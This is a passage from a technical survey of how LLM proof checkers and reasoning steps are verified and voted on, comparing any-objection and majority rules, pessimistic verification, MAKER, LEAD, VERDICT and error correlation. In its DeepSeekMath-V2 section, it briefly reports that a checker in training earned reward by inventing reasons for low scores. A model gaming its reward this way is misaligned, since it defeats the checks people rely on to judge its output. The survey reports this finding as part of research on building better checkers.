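The any-objection rule always rejects at least as many solutions as the majority, both flawed and sound, so neither rule is better for every checker. One way to compare them is to average the share of flawed solutions rejected and the share of sound ones accepted. In the example, that average is 85% for any objection and 58% for the majority. With false objections fixed at 3%, the majority scores higher once a single check catches more than about 72% of flaws. Above that point a majority catches most flaws anyway, and the any-objection rule's extra false rejections lower the average more than its extra catches raise it. If the checker wrongly objects 10% of the time, the majority scores higher from about 54%. These crossing points would shift for a user who minds one kind of error more than the other, as the later discussion of thresholds explains.

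### How often a single check finds the error

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often checkers catch mistakes in solutions to difficult maths problems. It used 80 problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and people with mathematical training spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

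Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as checkers and published two averages for each, from which the rates below follow.

| Checker | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The models hardly differ on correct steps. The weak ones fail because they pass nearly every step. In one solution to an olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general after proving it for a single input. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open checker, passed the step without mentioning the error. PRMs also did badly. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here.

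Pandit and colleagues then ran gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning effort and took a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts on each step, which gave no meaningful improvement over one verdict. Letting the same model reason at length in a single check raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that checking is a sequential task, so one long check works better than many short ones. A simpler explanation, based on the arithmetic above, is that a majority vote can't raise a catch rate that is below half, and a model scoring 59.7 almost certainly caught fewer than half of the wrong steps. They did not try rejecting a step whenever at least one verdict called it wrong.

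### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues did try it, under the name pessimistic verification, in three versions:

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof $n$ times.
- The chunked version, which they call "vertical", cuts the proof into pieces of at most $k$ lines and runs one check per piece. The checker receives the whole proof for context, with an instruction to look for errors only in its piece.
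- The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and drops the proof as soon as a round produces an objection. With $n$ rounds it makes at most $2^n - 1$ checks, and a second setting stops the pieces from becoming too short.

In every version, one objection is enough to reject the proof. The progressive version is designed to save money by starting with one cheap check for obvious errors and closely reading only the proofs that pass it.

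Huang and colleagues used three collections of proofs. They drew 300 from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted a proof as correct only if it had earned all seven points. They also used the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify. For university mathematics, they built a set of 1,054 problems from contests and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5 supplied the labels for this set, so they could use it only to test weaker models. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so a checker that accepts every proof scores zero.

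Majority voting barely changed this score on the 300 proofs, however many verdicts it combined, while the any-objection rule kept raising it as more verdicts were added. One ordinary check by GPT-5-mini scored 0.780, and progressive checking with three rounds scored 0.849. With progressive checking, acceptance of correct proofs fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, but rejection of flawed ones rose from about 68% to 84%.

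That 68% is an average over easy and hard flaws, so it can be consistent with Huang and colleagues' explanation that majority voting fails because finding an error is a low-probability event. If every flaw had a 68% chance of detection, a majority of five checks would catch 81%. Suppose instead that 60% of the flawed proofs contain a blunder that each check catches 95% of the time, and the rest contain a subtle error that each check catches 27% of the time. A single check still catches 68% overall, but a majority of five catches 65%, and rejecting a proof if any of the five checks objects catches 92%. Compared with a single check, the majority vote catches slightly more of the blunders but loses more detections among the subtle errors.

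Progressive checking is also much cheaper than repeating the whole check. The token counts below weight input and output by price.

| Checker and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole-proof checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
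| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 whole-proof checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

For GPT-5-mini, twelve plain checks were slightly more accurate than progressive checking but used five times as many tokens. Both methods improved accuracy more per token than longer reasoning did. Parallel checks can therefore beat longer reasoning, provided that the system doesn't combine them by majority vote.

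### Are the objections any good?

Accepting fewer "correct" proofs would be a serious problem if the proofs were all really correct. Huang and colleagues read a sample of those that progressive checking had rejected and sorted the objections by hand.

| Checker | Cases read | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error that the graders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
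| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Most of Gemini's apparent mistakes were therefore mistakes in the answer key. If the 20 cases from GPT-5-mini are typical, half of the "correct" proofs it rejected were flawed, and its true rate of false rejection was about 8% instead of 14%. The review is limited because Huang and colleagues judged the objections to their own method's verdicts and looked closely only at proofs that the checker rejected and the graders had passed. They assumed that when the checker accepted a proof the graders had failed, the checker was usually at fault.

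Strict rules suit strong checkers better because a strong checker's objections are usually justified, so most of the rejections that accumulate over many checks are deserved. With a weak checker, every check adds another chance of a false objection. If the false objection rate is 3% per check, 69% of sound proofs survive twelve independent checks. At 15%, only 14% do. Qwen3-30B-A3B's balanced F1 still rose more than GPT-5-mini's, because Qwen had been missing so many errors that it had a lot of room to improve. The strict rule was an improvement for users who want to find bad proofs, but Qwen's objections were close to useless for those who want to keep good proofs or know what is wrong with a proof.

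"Strong" here has to mean raising few groundless objections, which isn't the same as being newer or more capable. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested several leading models from the first half of 2026 on advanced mathematical proofs. In each cell below, the first number is the share of sound proofs accepted and the second is the share of flawed proofs rejected. The last two columns are calculated from the measured rates, assuming that verdicts are independent and every proof is equally hard to judge.

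| Checker | One check, measured | Majority of five | Any objection among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96%, 47% | over 99.9%, 45% | 84%, 96% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 53%, 64% | 56%, 74% | 4%, 99% |

The any-objection rule looks far better for Claude Opus 4.8, but with GPT-5.5 it would reject nearly every proof, so a majority vote is more sensible there. Real verdicts would change less than this because some proofs are much easier to judge than others. Some of GPT-5.5's objections may also be to real errors missing from the labels, as in the review above.

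Weak checkers can also be too strict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs it saw, and no rule for combining verdicts can correct a checker like that. Gemini 3.1 was the only leading model that never passed a faulty proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models and found that they still fall short of agreement with experts.

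The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120B different prompts for the same 204 competition proofs and took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. With a moderate prompt, the model accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt that demanded rigorous justification of every step, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct. The second prompt already makes the checker so strict that rejecting a proof after any single objection would leave few proofs accepted.

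Mahdavi and colleagues also directly tested strictness over steps. On 429 proofs, gpt-oss-120B either judged the whole proof or judged each step separately, with the proof passing only if all its steps passed. The stepwise rule raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74% to 89%, but it lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted from 79% to 36%. Overall accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%. They conclude that judging whole proofs works best. But by the same figures, the stepwise rule accepted only about 1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 8% for whole-proof judging, so someone who mainly fears accepting a flawed proof could reasonably prefer it.

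### Objections as material for revision

In a system that searches for a proof, the model can use an objection to repair the proof. A false objection then leads to an unnecessary round of revision rather than the rejection of a sound proof.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop. (They are a different team from the one behind pessimistic verification, and the rigorous prompt in Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison is based on theirs.) Their system works as follows:

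1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it with a fresh allowance of reasoning tokens.
2. A checker goes through the solution and writes a report, which separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes objections that it finds mistaken.
4. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to the second stage.
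5. When a solution seems ready, the checker runs five times, and the system accepts the solution only if it passes every time.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 solutions and picked the best one themselves. In an outside evaluation on a 2025 contest for university students, the system scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 57.7% alone. Huang and Yang report no figures for the checker itself, but they judge from long use that it seldom misses a critical error and often flags gaps that a mathematician would not count as gaps. Their results show that the whole loop works, but not how much the five passes contribute.

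Huang and colleagues came closer to doing so by putting different checks into a similar loop. Without any checking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and used 129,000 tokens. It scored 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round (1.31 million tokens) and 22 with progressive checking (985,000 tokens). Most of the gain from checking came from Problem 3, which rose from 0 points to 6 with whole-proof checks and 7 with progressive checking. Problem 1 accounts for four of the five points separating the two kinds of checking, and on Problem 5 both loops scored lower than the unaided model. With one graded run per method, this is weak evidence that progressive checking finds better proofs, though it did use fewer tokens than whole-proof checking.

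It is also odd that a newer model earned only 22 points when Huang and Yang report five solved problems, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Huang and Yang ran their procedure repeatedly to obtain a correct solution, whereas Huang and colleagues worked within a controlled budget and did their own grading.

Huang and colleagues ran each experiment three times on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 contest problems chosen to be harder than the average IMO problem. Accuracy rose over the rounds of revision with every kind of check, and progressive checking reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens. In some cases the revision loop turned a correct solution into a wrong one, so false objections do some harm even when the model is free to revise. The problems have short answers, and the scores measure only whether those answers were right.

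### Sixty-four checks on every proof

The most extreme version is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and grade them 0, 0.5 or 1. For the hardest problems, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then pairs each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight of that proof's reviews, preferring reviews that found problems, and writes a new proof from each pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

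If each check wrongly objected 3% of the time, a sound proof would pass all 64 independent checks only 14% of the time. For half of the sound proofs to pass, the rate would have to be about 1%. Such losses are acceptable in a search with hundreds of candidates, because only one proof needs to pass.

Experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For each problem it fully solved, a proof had passed all 64 checks. When it failed, it had usually identified the real faults in its own proof, so the checks indicated which results to trust.

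Shao and colleagues also ran into nonsense objections. In training, a checker could earn full marks for giving a bad proof a low score even if it invented the reasons. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the fault described in an objection really exists and justifies the score. This raised the average quality of the reviews, as rated by the second checker, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

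One method combines the two kinds of check to label proofs automatically. Several reviewers look for faults, and a majority vote decides whether each reported fault is real. A proof gets the lowest score any reviewer gave it if enough of the reviews giving that score survive the vote. It counts as correct if no reviewer finds a real fault. The remaining cases go to human experts or are left out. Most checks miss subtle errors, so one success has to be enough. Judging an error that someone has already pointed out is easier, and a majority of judges who are usually right is more reliable than a single judge.

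*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research mathematics, also uses the content of the objections. It merges duplicate criticisms, keeps the distinct ones, and rejects a proof for a single concrete fatal defect, no matter how many general approvals the proof has received.

### Who gets a veto

When the verdicts come from several models, how well an any-objection rule works depends on whether each model adds valid objections that the others miss. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested this on 300 proofs with three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model, each giving eight verdicts. The most selective version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs. Requiring a second selective version to agree removed six of them and cut the false acceptance rate from 4.5% to 1.1%. Requiring a permissive version to agree instead removed only two. Adding the permissive version to the two selective ones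 removed two more proofs, both correct.

If every proof counts as either correct or incorrect, the published rates imply that about 120 of the 300 proofs were correct and that the panel of two accepted only about 23 of those. The experimenters had chosen the set to contain many difficult cases, so the panel may reject a smaller share of correct proofs in ordinary use.

A technical fault can also act as a veto. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, recorded everything a proof-search system did in three long runs on open problems. The system accepted a proof only if three models approved it, and it counted a missing or unreadable reply as a rejection. In 10 of 12 verification rounds, at least one model returned nothing usable, so no proof could have passed, and the system reported no error. But the rule was useful when the panel worked. One model approved three supposed solutions to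 an open problem, all of which GPT rejected. With that model as the only checker, the system would have announced a solution three times.

Some rules fall between the two extremes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models vetoed it caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Missing replies, 9.7% of verdicts, counted as no veto, so they hardly affected this rule, but they did affect the majority vote.

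Jain and colleagues chose four vetoes because that threshold best predicted what share of each model's feedback was valid, which isn't quite the same as judging individual items well. With about 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the rule wrongly rejected roughly 4% of all items and wrongly accepted roughly 5%, so these errors nearly cancelled in the total. A user who needs to catch bad items would probably want to require fewer vetoes.

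### Repeating a check or changing it

Repeating a check helps only while new runs find new errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested how long repeated checks keep finding them. It compared ordinary checks with a method that first rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The checker judges one module at a time, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, and another call to the model decides which of the reported faults matter. Both methods kept every error that any run reported.

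On Hard2Verify, eight runs of either method with GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Both methods did much worse on research papers. On 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, eight runs of either method missed roughly 40% of the errors and reported several others per paper that matched no known mistake. Some of those may be real errors that the authors never noticed.

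The last test used GPT-5.5 to check 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One ordinary check found 54% of these errors. Further checks found almost no more, so they mainly added objections that the referees had not made. The modular method found 66% in one run and 71% with repeats, though with only 24 errors, that five-point gain is about one error. Switching from the ordinary check to the modular method gained 12 points, more than repeating either one did.

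## Voting on individual steps

Filters, weights and repeated checks can only help if the model has produced at least one chain without errors, and in a long task it may not have. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps has no errors with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. For 1,000 steps the probability is 0.004%, so a user would have to sample about 23,000 chains on average to get one without errors.

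The alternative is to sample several candidates for the next step only, choose one by a vote or a check, add it to the chain, and repeat. Later steps can then depend on a mistake only if it wins the vote or passes the check. This should matter most for agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, voting over finished runs added little because early actions caused the damage.

### How MAKER votes

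Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that votes on every step of a task. It works as follows:

1. Split the task into the smallest possible steps and give each one to a separate model call, which sees the instructions and the current state but none of the earlier reasoning.
2. Sample answers for the step, and discard any response that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. Count identical answers until one of them leads every other by $k$ votes.
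4. Pass the state that results from the winning answer to the next call.

To work out how reliable this is, suppose a call gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and the original is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped one. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins. If all $m$ steps have the same $p$, and the votes are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

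$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-m}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the formula gives the following results.

| Steps | One call per step | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 99% |

Solving for $k$ gives the smallest lead that reaches a target $P$:

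$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(P^{-1/m} - 1)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} \right\rceil.$$

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, $m$. At 99% accuracy per vote, a task must become about 99 times as long before the required lead increases by one vote. Each step takes roughly $k/(2p-1)$ calls, where $k$ is the lead and $p$ is the accuracy. A 95% chance of completing a million-step task correctly therefore requires a lead of four and about four calls per step at 99% accuracy, but a lead of 42 and about 210 calls per step at 60%. No lead is large enough if accuracy is 50% or below.

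The steps also have to be small to limit the cost. If one call handled 1,000 steps, two responses would count as agreeing only if they matched on all 1,000. At 99% accuracy per step, that would multiply the expected cost by about 23,000, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had mostly failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and accepting each move once it led by three votes.

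The votes weren't fully independent. In the full task, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting, which would practically never happen if every step had the same small error rate. Two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps hadn't revealed this, because no step went wrong in both.

Discarding suspicious responses helped with these steps. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Removing the long responses barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. An earlier version of the program tried to repair badly formatted answers, which made these double errors more common.

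### What the puzzle supplies

The Towers of Hanoi has several features that most questions lack. Each step moves one disk, so nobody has to decide where a step begins and ends. Answers can be compared by exact match. The current position of the disks gives the next call all the information it needs. The prompt also included a strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out.

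Two good next steps in a proof may use different words or pursue different ideas, so counting identical texts would split the vote between them. Voting on steps also requires a way to break the problem into steps. Meyerson and colleagues had models propose and vote on ways to break up the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the early results promising. They leave open whether some important problems can't be broken up this way.

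### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

A step vote can fail even on a puzzle with all these advantages. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one called Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces along a line by sliding and jumping them. It takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 255 for $n = 15$, far fewer than a million. The prompt again included the optimal strategy.

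Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Extra votes on those steps make the wrong move more likely to win. Later calls can't undo that move because each one starts afresh from the current state. The table shows how often each method completed the puzzle.

| Model | $n$ | One call per step | Step vote, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
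| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With GPT-5.2, the step vote nearly always succeeded on puzzles of size 16 and never on puzzles of size 15, so length can't be the main cause of failure. A single bad step is enough to fail a puzzle, and whether one occurs depends on the puzzle size and the model.

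LEAD, the method in the last column, samples $n$ answers for the next step and accepts the step if they are unanimous. If they aren't, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD then votes on the current step using these longer predictions. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. For o4-mini, predicting further ahead slightly reduced accuracy on easy steps, so there is reason to do it only when the samples disagree.

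However, the unanimity test can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model made the same error on a step 95% of the time, all 14 samples would agree on the error about half the time, and LEAD would accept it without looking ahead. LEAD also did worse than the plain step vote in one case in the table, with Qwen at $n = 14$.

### Asking again until a checker accepts

A checker can replace the vote when good steps don't match word for word. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which a model proposes a step and a checker judges it in light of the steps already accepted. If the checker rejects the step, the model tries again. After too many rejections at the same step, the system stops and outputs "I don't know".

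They call a model *α-good* on a problem if, whenever all the steps so far are correct, it has at least probability $\alpha$ of proposing a correct next one. With independent proposals, the chance that $n$ tries contain no correct step is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is below $e^{-\alpha n}$. To keep the chance of this happening anywhere in $m$ steps below $\delta$, it is enough to allow

$$n = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

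tries per step. The paper's limit has the same form, $O(\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{Gm}{\delta})$, where $G$ is the number of models proposing steps. It is enough for one of them to be good at each step, so different models can contribute different kinds of reasoning.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the chain has 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$. The limit is 93 tries per step, and with a perfect checker the model makes at most ten tries per step on average. Without a checker, the model's chance of writing the whole chain correctly could be as low as $10^{-100}$.

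Balcan and colleagues also cover a checker that has to learn from examples. Let $\gamma$ be the share of problems on which the models are α-good, and let $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ be error rates that depend on how many false acceptances and false rejections the training method can make. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, training produces a system with two properties:

- It outputs a chain with an incorrect step on at most a share $\varepsilon_s$ of problems.
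- It answers "I don't know" on at most a share $(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The candidates that training can choose from must include a perfect checker, and new problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems. Training requires either expert labels or a complete list of the correct solutions to each training problem. A step must also count as correct only if it is true and makes progress, since otherwise the loop could accept true statements that don't help solve the problem. Most step checkers judge only whether a step is true.

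The analysis also compares majority and unanimity votes among candidate checkers. Suppose training starts with 1,024 candidates, one of them perfect, and eliminates those that misjudge a step. If the system accepts a step when most of the remaining candidates accept it, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it requires all of them to accept, it never accepts a bad step, because the perfect checker would reject it. But a false rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so there may be as many as 1,023 false rejections. Allowing one false acceptance can sometimes avoid nearly all of them.

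Balcan and colleagues consider false acceptances the worse error, because the system builds on them, while a false rejection often requires only another try. The difference is large when the model is weak, because every retry gives a bad step another chance to get through. Suppose the model is right one time in ten and the checker passes 90% of good steps and 5% of bad ones. Only two-thirds of accepted steps are right, and a five-step chain is entirely correct 13% of the time. For a 100-step chain to be entirely correct 90% of the time, the checker could pass only about one bad step in 9,500. False rejections can also cause errors. The paper constructs a model that starts proposing a hidden bad step after the checker wrongly rejects a good one, and a checker trained only on examples without such rejections would not have seen that step.

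### Judges with different jobs

In *VERDICT*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) use three judges to select each reasoning step when answering questions about images. At each step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes three candidates, then scores each between 0 and 1 under three prompts, one for each judge. The visual judge assesses whether the image supports the step, the logical judge whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge whether it stays relevant to the question.

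VERDICT then moves the scores towards one another. If $x_i$ is judge $i$'s original score, the adjusted score $s_i$ satisfies

$$s_i = \frac{\bar{s}_{-i} + \lambda_i x_i}{1 + \lambda_i},$$

where $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the mean adjusted score of the other two judges. A larger $\lambda_i$ keeps a score closer to its original value. The settings are 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. A candidate passes if its adjusted scores average above 0.6 and differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average. The system adds the passing candidate with the highest average. If none passes, which happens on about 15% of steps, it takes the one with the highest average minus spread.

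A candidate with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 passes. A candidate with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 has the same mean, but its scores become 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77, with a spread of 0.11, so it fails.

In this example the adjustment raises the mean from 0.70 to 0.71, although Sinha and colleagues say it leaves the mean unchanged. The equations preserve a weighted mean, with the $\lambda_i$ as weights. If the visual judge gives the 0.3 instead, the adjusted mean is 0.66, and if the contextual judge does, it is 0.73. So VERDICT also gives the visual judge more weight, which is sensible for questions about images but is unrelated to measuring disagreement.

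The table shows average accuracy on six sets of image questions, with the same judges throughout.

| How the system chooses each step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 66.31% |
| Highest minimum score | 66.90% |
| Majority of judges above 0.5, then highest mean | 67.13% |
| Low variance, then highest mean | 67.65% |
| Highest mean | 68.70% |
| VERDICT | 70.15% |

A plain average accounts for more than 60% of the gain. Disagreement was a weak signal of which chains were wrong. Using the spread to separate wrong chains from right ones scored about 0.65, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On one of the six sets, the acceptance test made the result worse. The normal setting gave 59.0%, while a cut-off too high for any candidate to pass gave 60.6%.

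VERDICT also beat an answer vote by 5.5 points; the vote averaged 64.61%. The vote did worse than the model without any selection, by almost seven points on a set of school science diagrams. Answer voting usually raises average accuracy, so this was probably a weak version, and the 5.5-point lead likely overstates the advantage of choosing steps. VERDICT took 3.8 times as long as the unaided model when its calls ran one after another. It can't help when all the judges are confidently wrong, which is a real risk when one model serves as all three.

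### Checking where finished chains diverge

Step checks can also focus on the points where complete chains disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges the chains from several agents into a tree. Steps with similar meanings share a node, and the tree forks where the chains diverge. At each fork, an auditor model receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks a branch. The system follows these choices to an answer.

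In one of their examples, three agents work out how many pizzas to buy. One adds cheese and pepperoni slices together although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts an extra person. Both errors are easy to see where the agents' reasoning diverges, because the auditor can compare them with the correct step.

The auditor was trained on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. With groups of three agents, it beat the plain vote by an average of about 3.2 points across four ways of organising the agents and four test sets. It used 973 tokens per question, on top of those for writing the chains, while a judge that read all the chains in full used 1,762.

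On GSM8K, the auditor found the right answer in 65% of cases where only a minority of agents had it, but lost it in 2.7% of cases where the majority had it. Ma and Zhang call these rescues and regressions. At these rates, auditing raises accuracy as long as cases where the majority is right are less than about 24 times as common as cases where only a minority is. Auditing helps less as the agents improve. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

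Yang and colleagues also tested question answering that relies on facts.

| Method | MuSiQue (several linked facts) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of three | 29.79% | 59.87% |
| Judge reads the full chains | 30.45% | 58.53% |
| Auditor, prompted only | 32.31% | 60.93% |
| Auditor, trained | 34.17% | 63.37% |

The untrained auditor did better than the judge on both sets, so focusing on the forks seems to help even without training. The method changes nothing when all three agents agree, and on MuSiQue they were right in only 37.6% of those cases. No agent had the right answer in 83% of the MuSiQue cases that the vote got wrong. The trained auditor corrected 65% of the other wrong votes, where at least one agent had the right answer.

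### What a committed step rules out

The auditor has complete alternatives to compare, but MAKER and VERDICT finish with a single chain. Suppose a problem has nine steps that the model gets right 99% of the time and one hard step that it gets right 40% of the time, giving the same wrong answer whenever it misses. Voting on the hard step until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of five lowers this to 12%. Ten complete chains include at least one fully correct chain 99% of the time. A vote over their final answers would probably still fail, but a good checker could find a correct chain. If a step vote chooses wrongly, a checker can't do this because the only remaining chain contains the error.

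Voting on each step records how close each decision was. A user might want to examine the step in MAKER that took 18 rounds, for instance. But if the model nearly always makes the same mistake on a step, the wrong answer wins quickly and the record shows no sign of a problem.

Choosing step by step can also remove variety without any single bad decision, because a small preference for one kind of step, repeated often enough, can exclude most other solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is valid. Suppose a checker overrates strings that end in a by 10%. Each new letter is then an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Every string is still valid, but after 10,000 letters it has about 5,240 a's, far more than a valid string chosen uniformly at random would usually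 have.

Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the program delete steps. It moves at random through the tree of partial solutions, going forward or back with probabilities based on the scores. This also lets it remove a mistake that a checker notices one step late. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the results don't get worse as the solutions get longer. In tests that included balanced brackets and Python test cases, the method matched the intended distribution of outputs better than simpler sampling methods.

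Another option is to run the whole step-by-step procedure several times and put the finished chains to a vote, as Fadeeva and colleagues did.

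## When chains and checkers share the same errors

A vote can correct a mistake only if enough voters avoid it, and a check can catch one only if the checker doesn't share it. *Error correlation* measures how strongly voters or checkers tend to fail on the same cases. Each voter scores 1 on a question if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. The error correlation $\rho$ of two voters is the ordinary correlation between their scores over a set of questions. It is 0 if knowing whether one voter erred doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if both err on exactly the same questions.

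### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose $N$ voters are each right with probability $s$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. A single vote, counted as 1 or 0, has variance $s(1-s)$. The variance of the total is the sum of $N$ such variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho s(1-s)$ each. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{N}\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

For independent votes the bracket is 1. Correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective number of votes*:

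$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Eight votes at $\rho = 0.3$ are equivalent to $8/3.1$, or about 2.6, independent votes. Adding more votes cannot raise this above $1/\rho$, which is about 3.3 here. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several members of one household.

The formula describes how precisely the share of right votes estimates average accuracy. Bay and Yearick point out that it is exact only for that share, and it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Two invented benchmarks with two options per question illustrate this. On the first, a model is right 60% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and always right on the rest. On the second, it is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. On both, a single chain is right 70% of the time and $\rho$ is $1/7$, so the effective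 number of votes is the same on both benchmarks for any given $N$. But a majority vote over many chains gets every question right on the first benchmark and only 75% right on the second.

A low effective number is a good reason not to treat nine agreeing votes as nine pieces of evidence, but it would be a mistake to calculate accuracy by putting 2.6 into Condorcet's formula.

### Two measurements that seem to disagree

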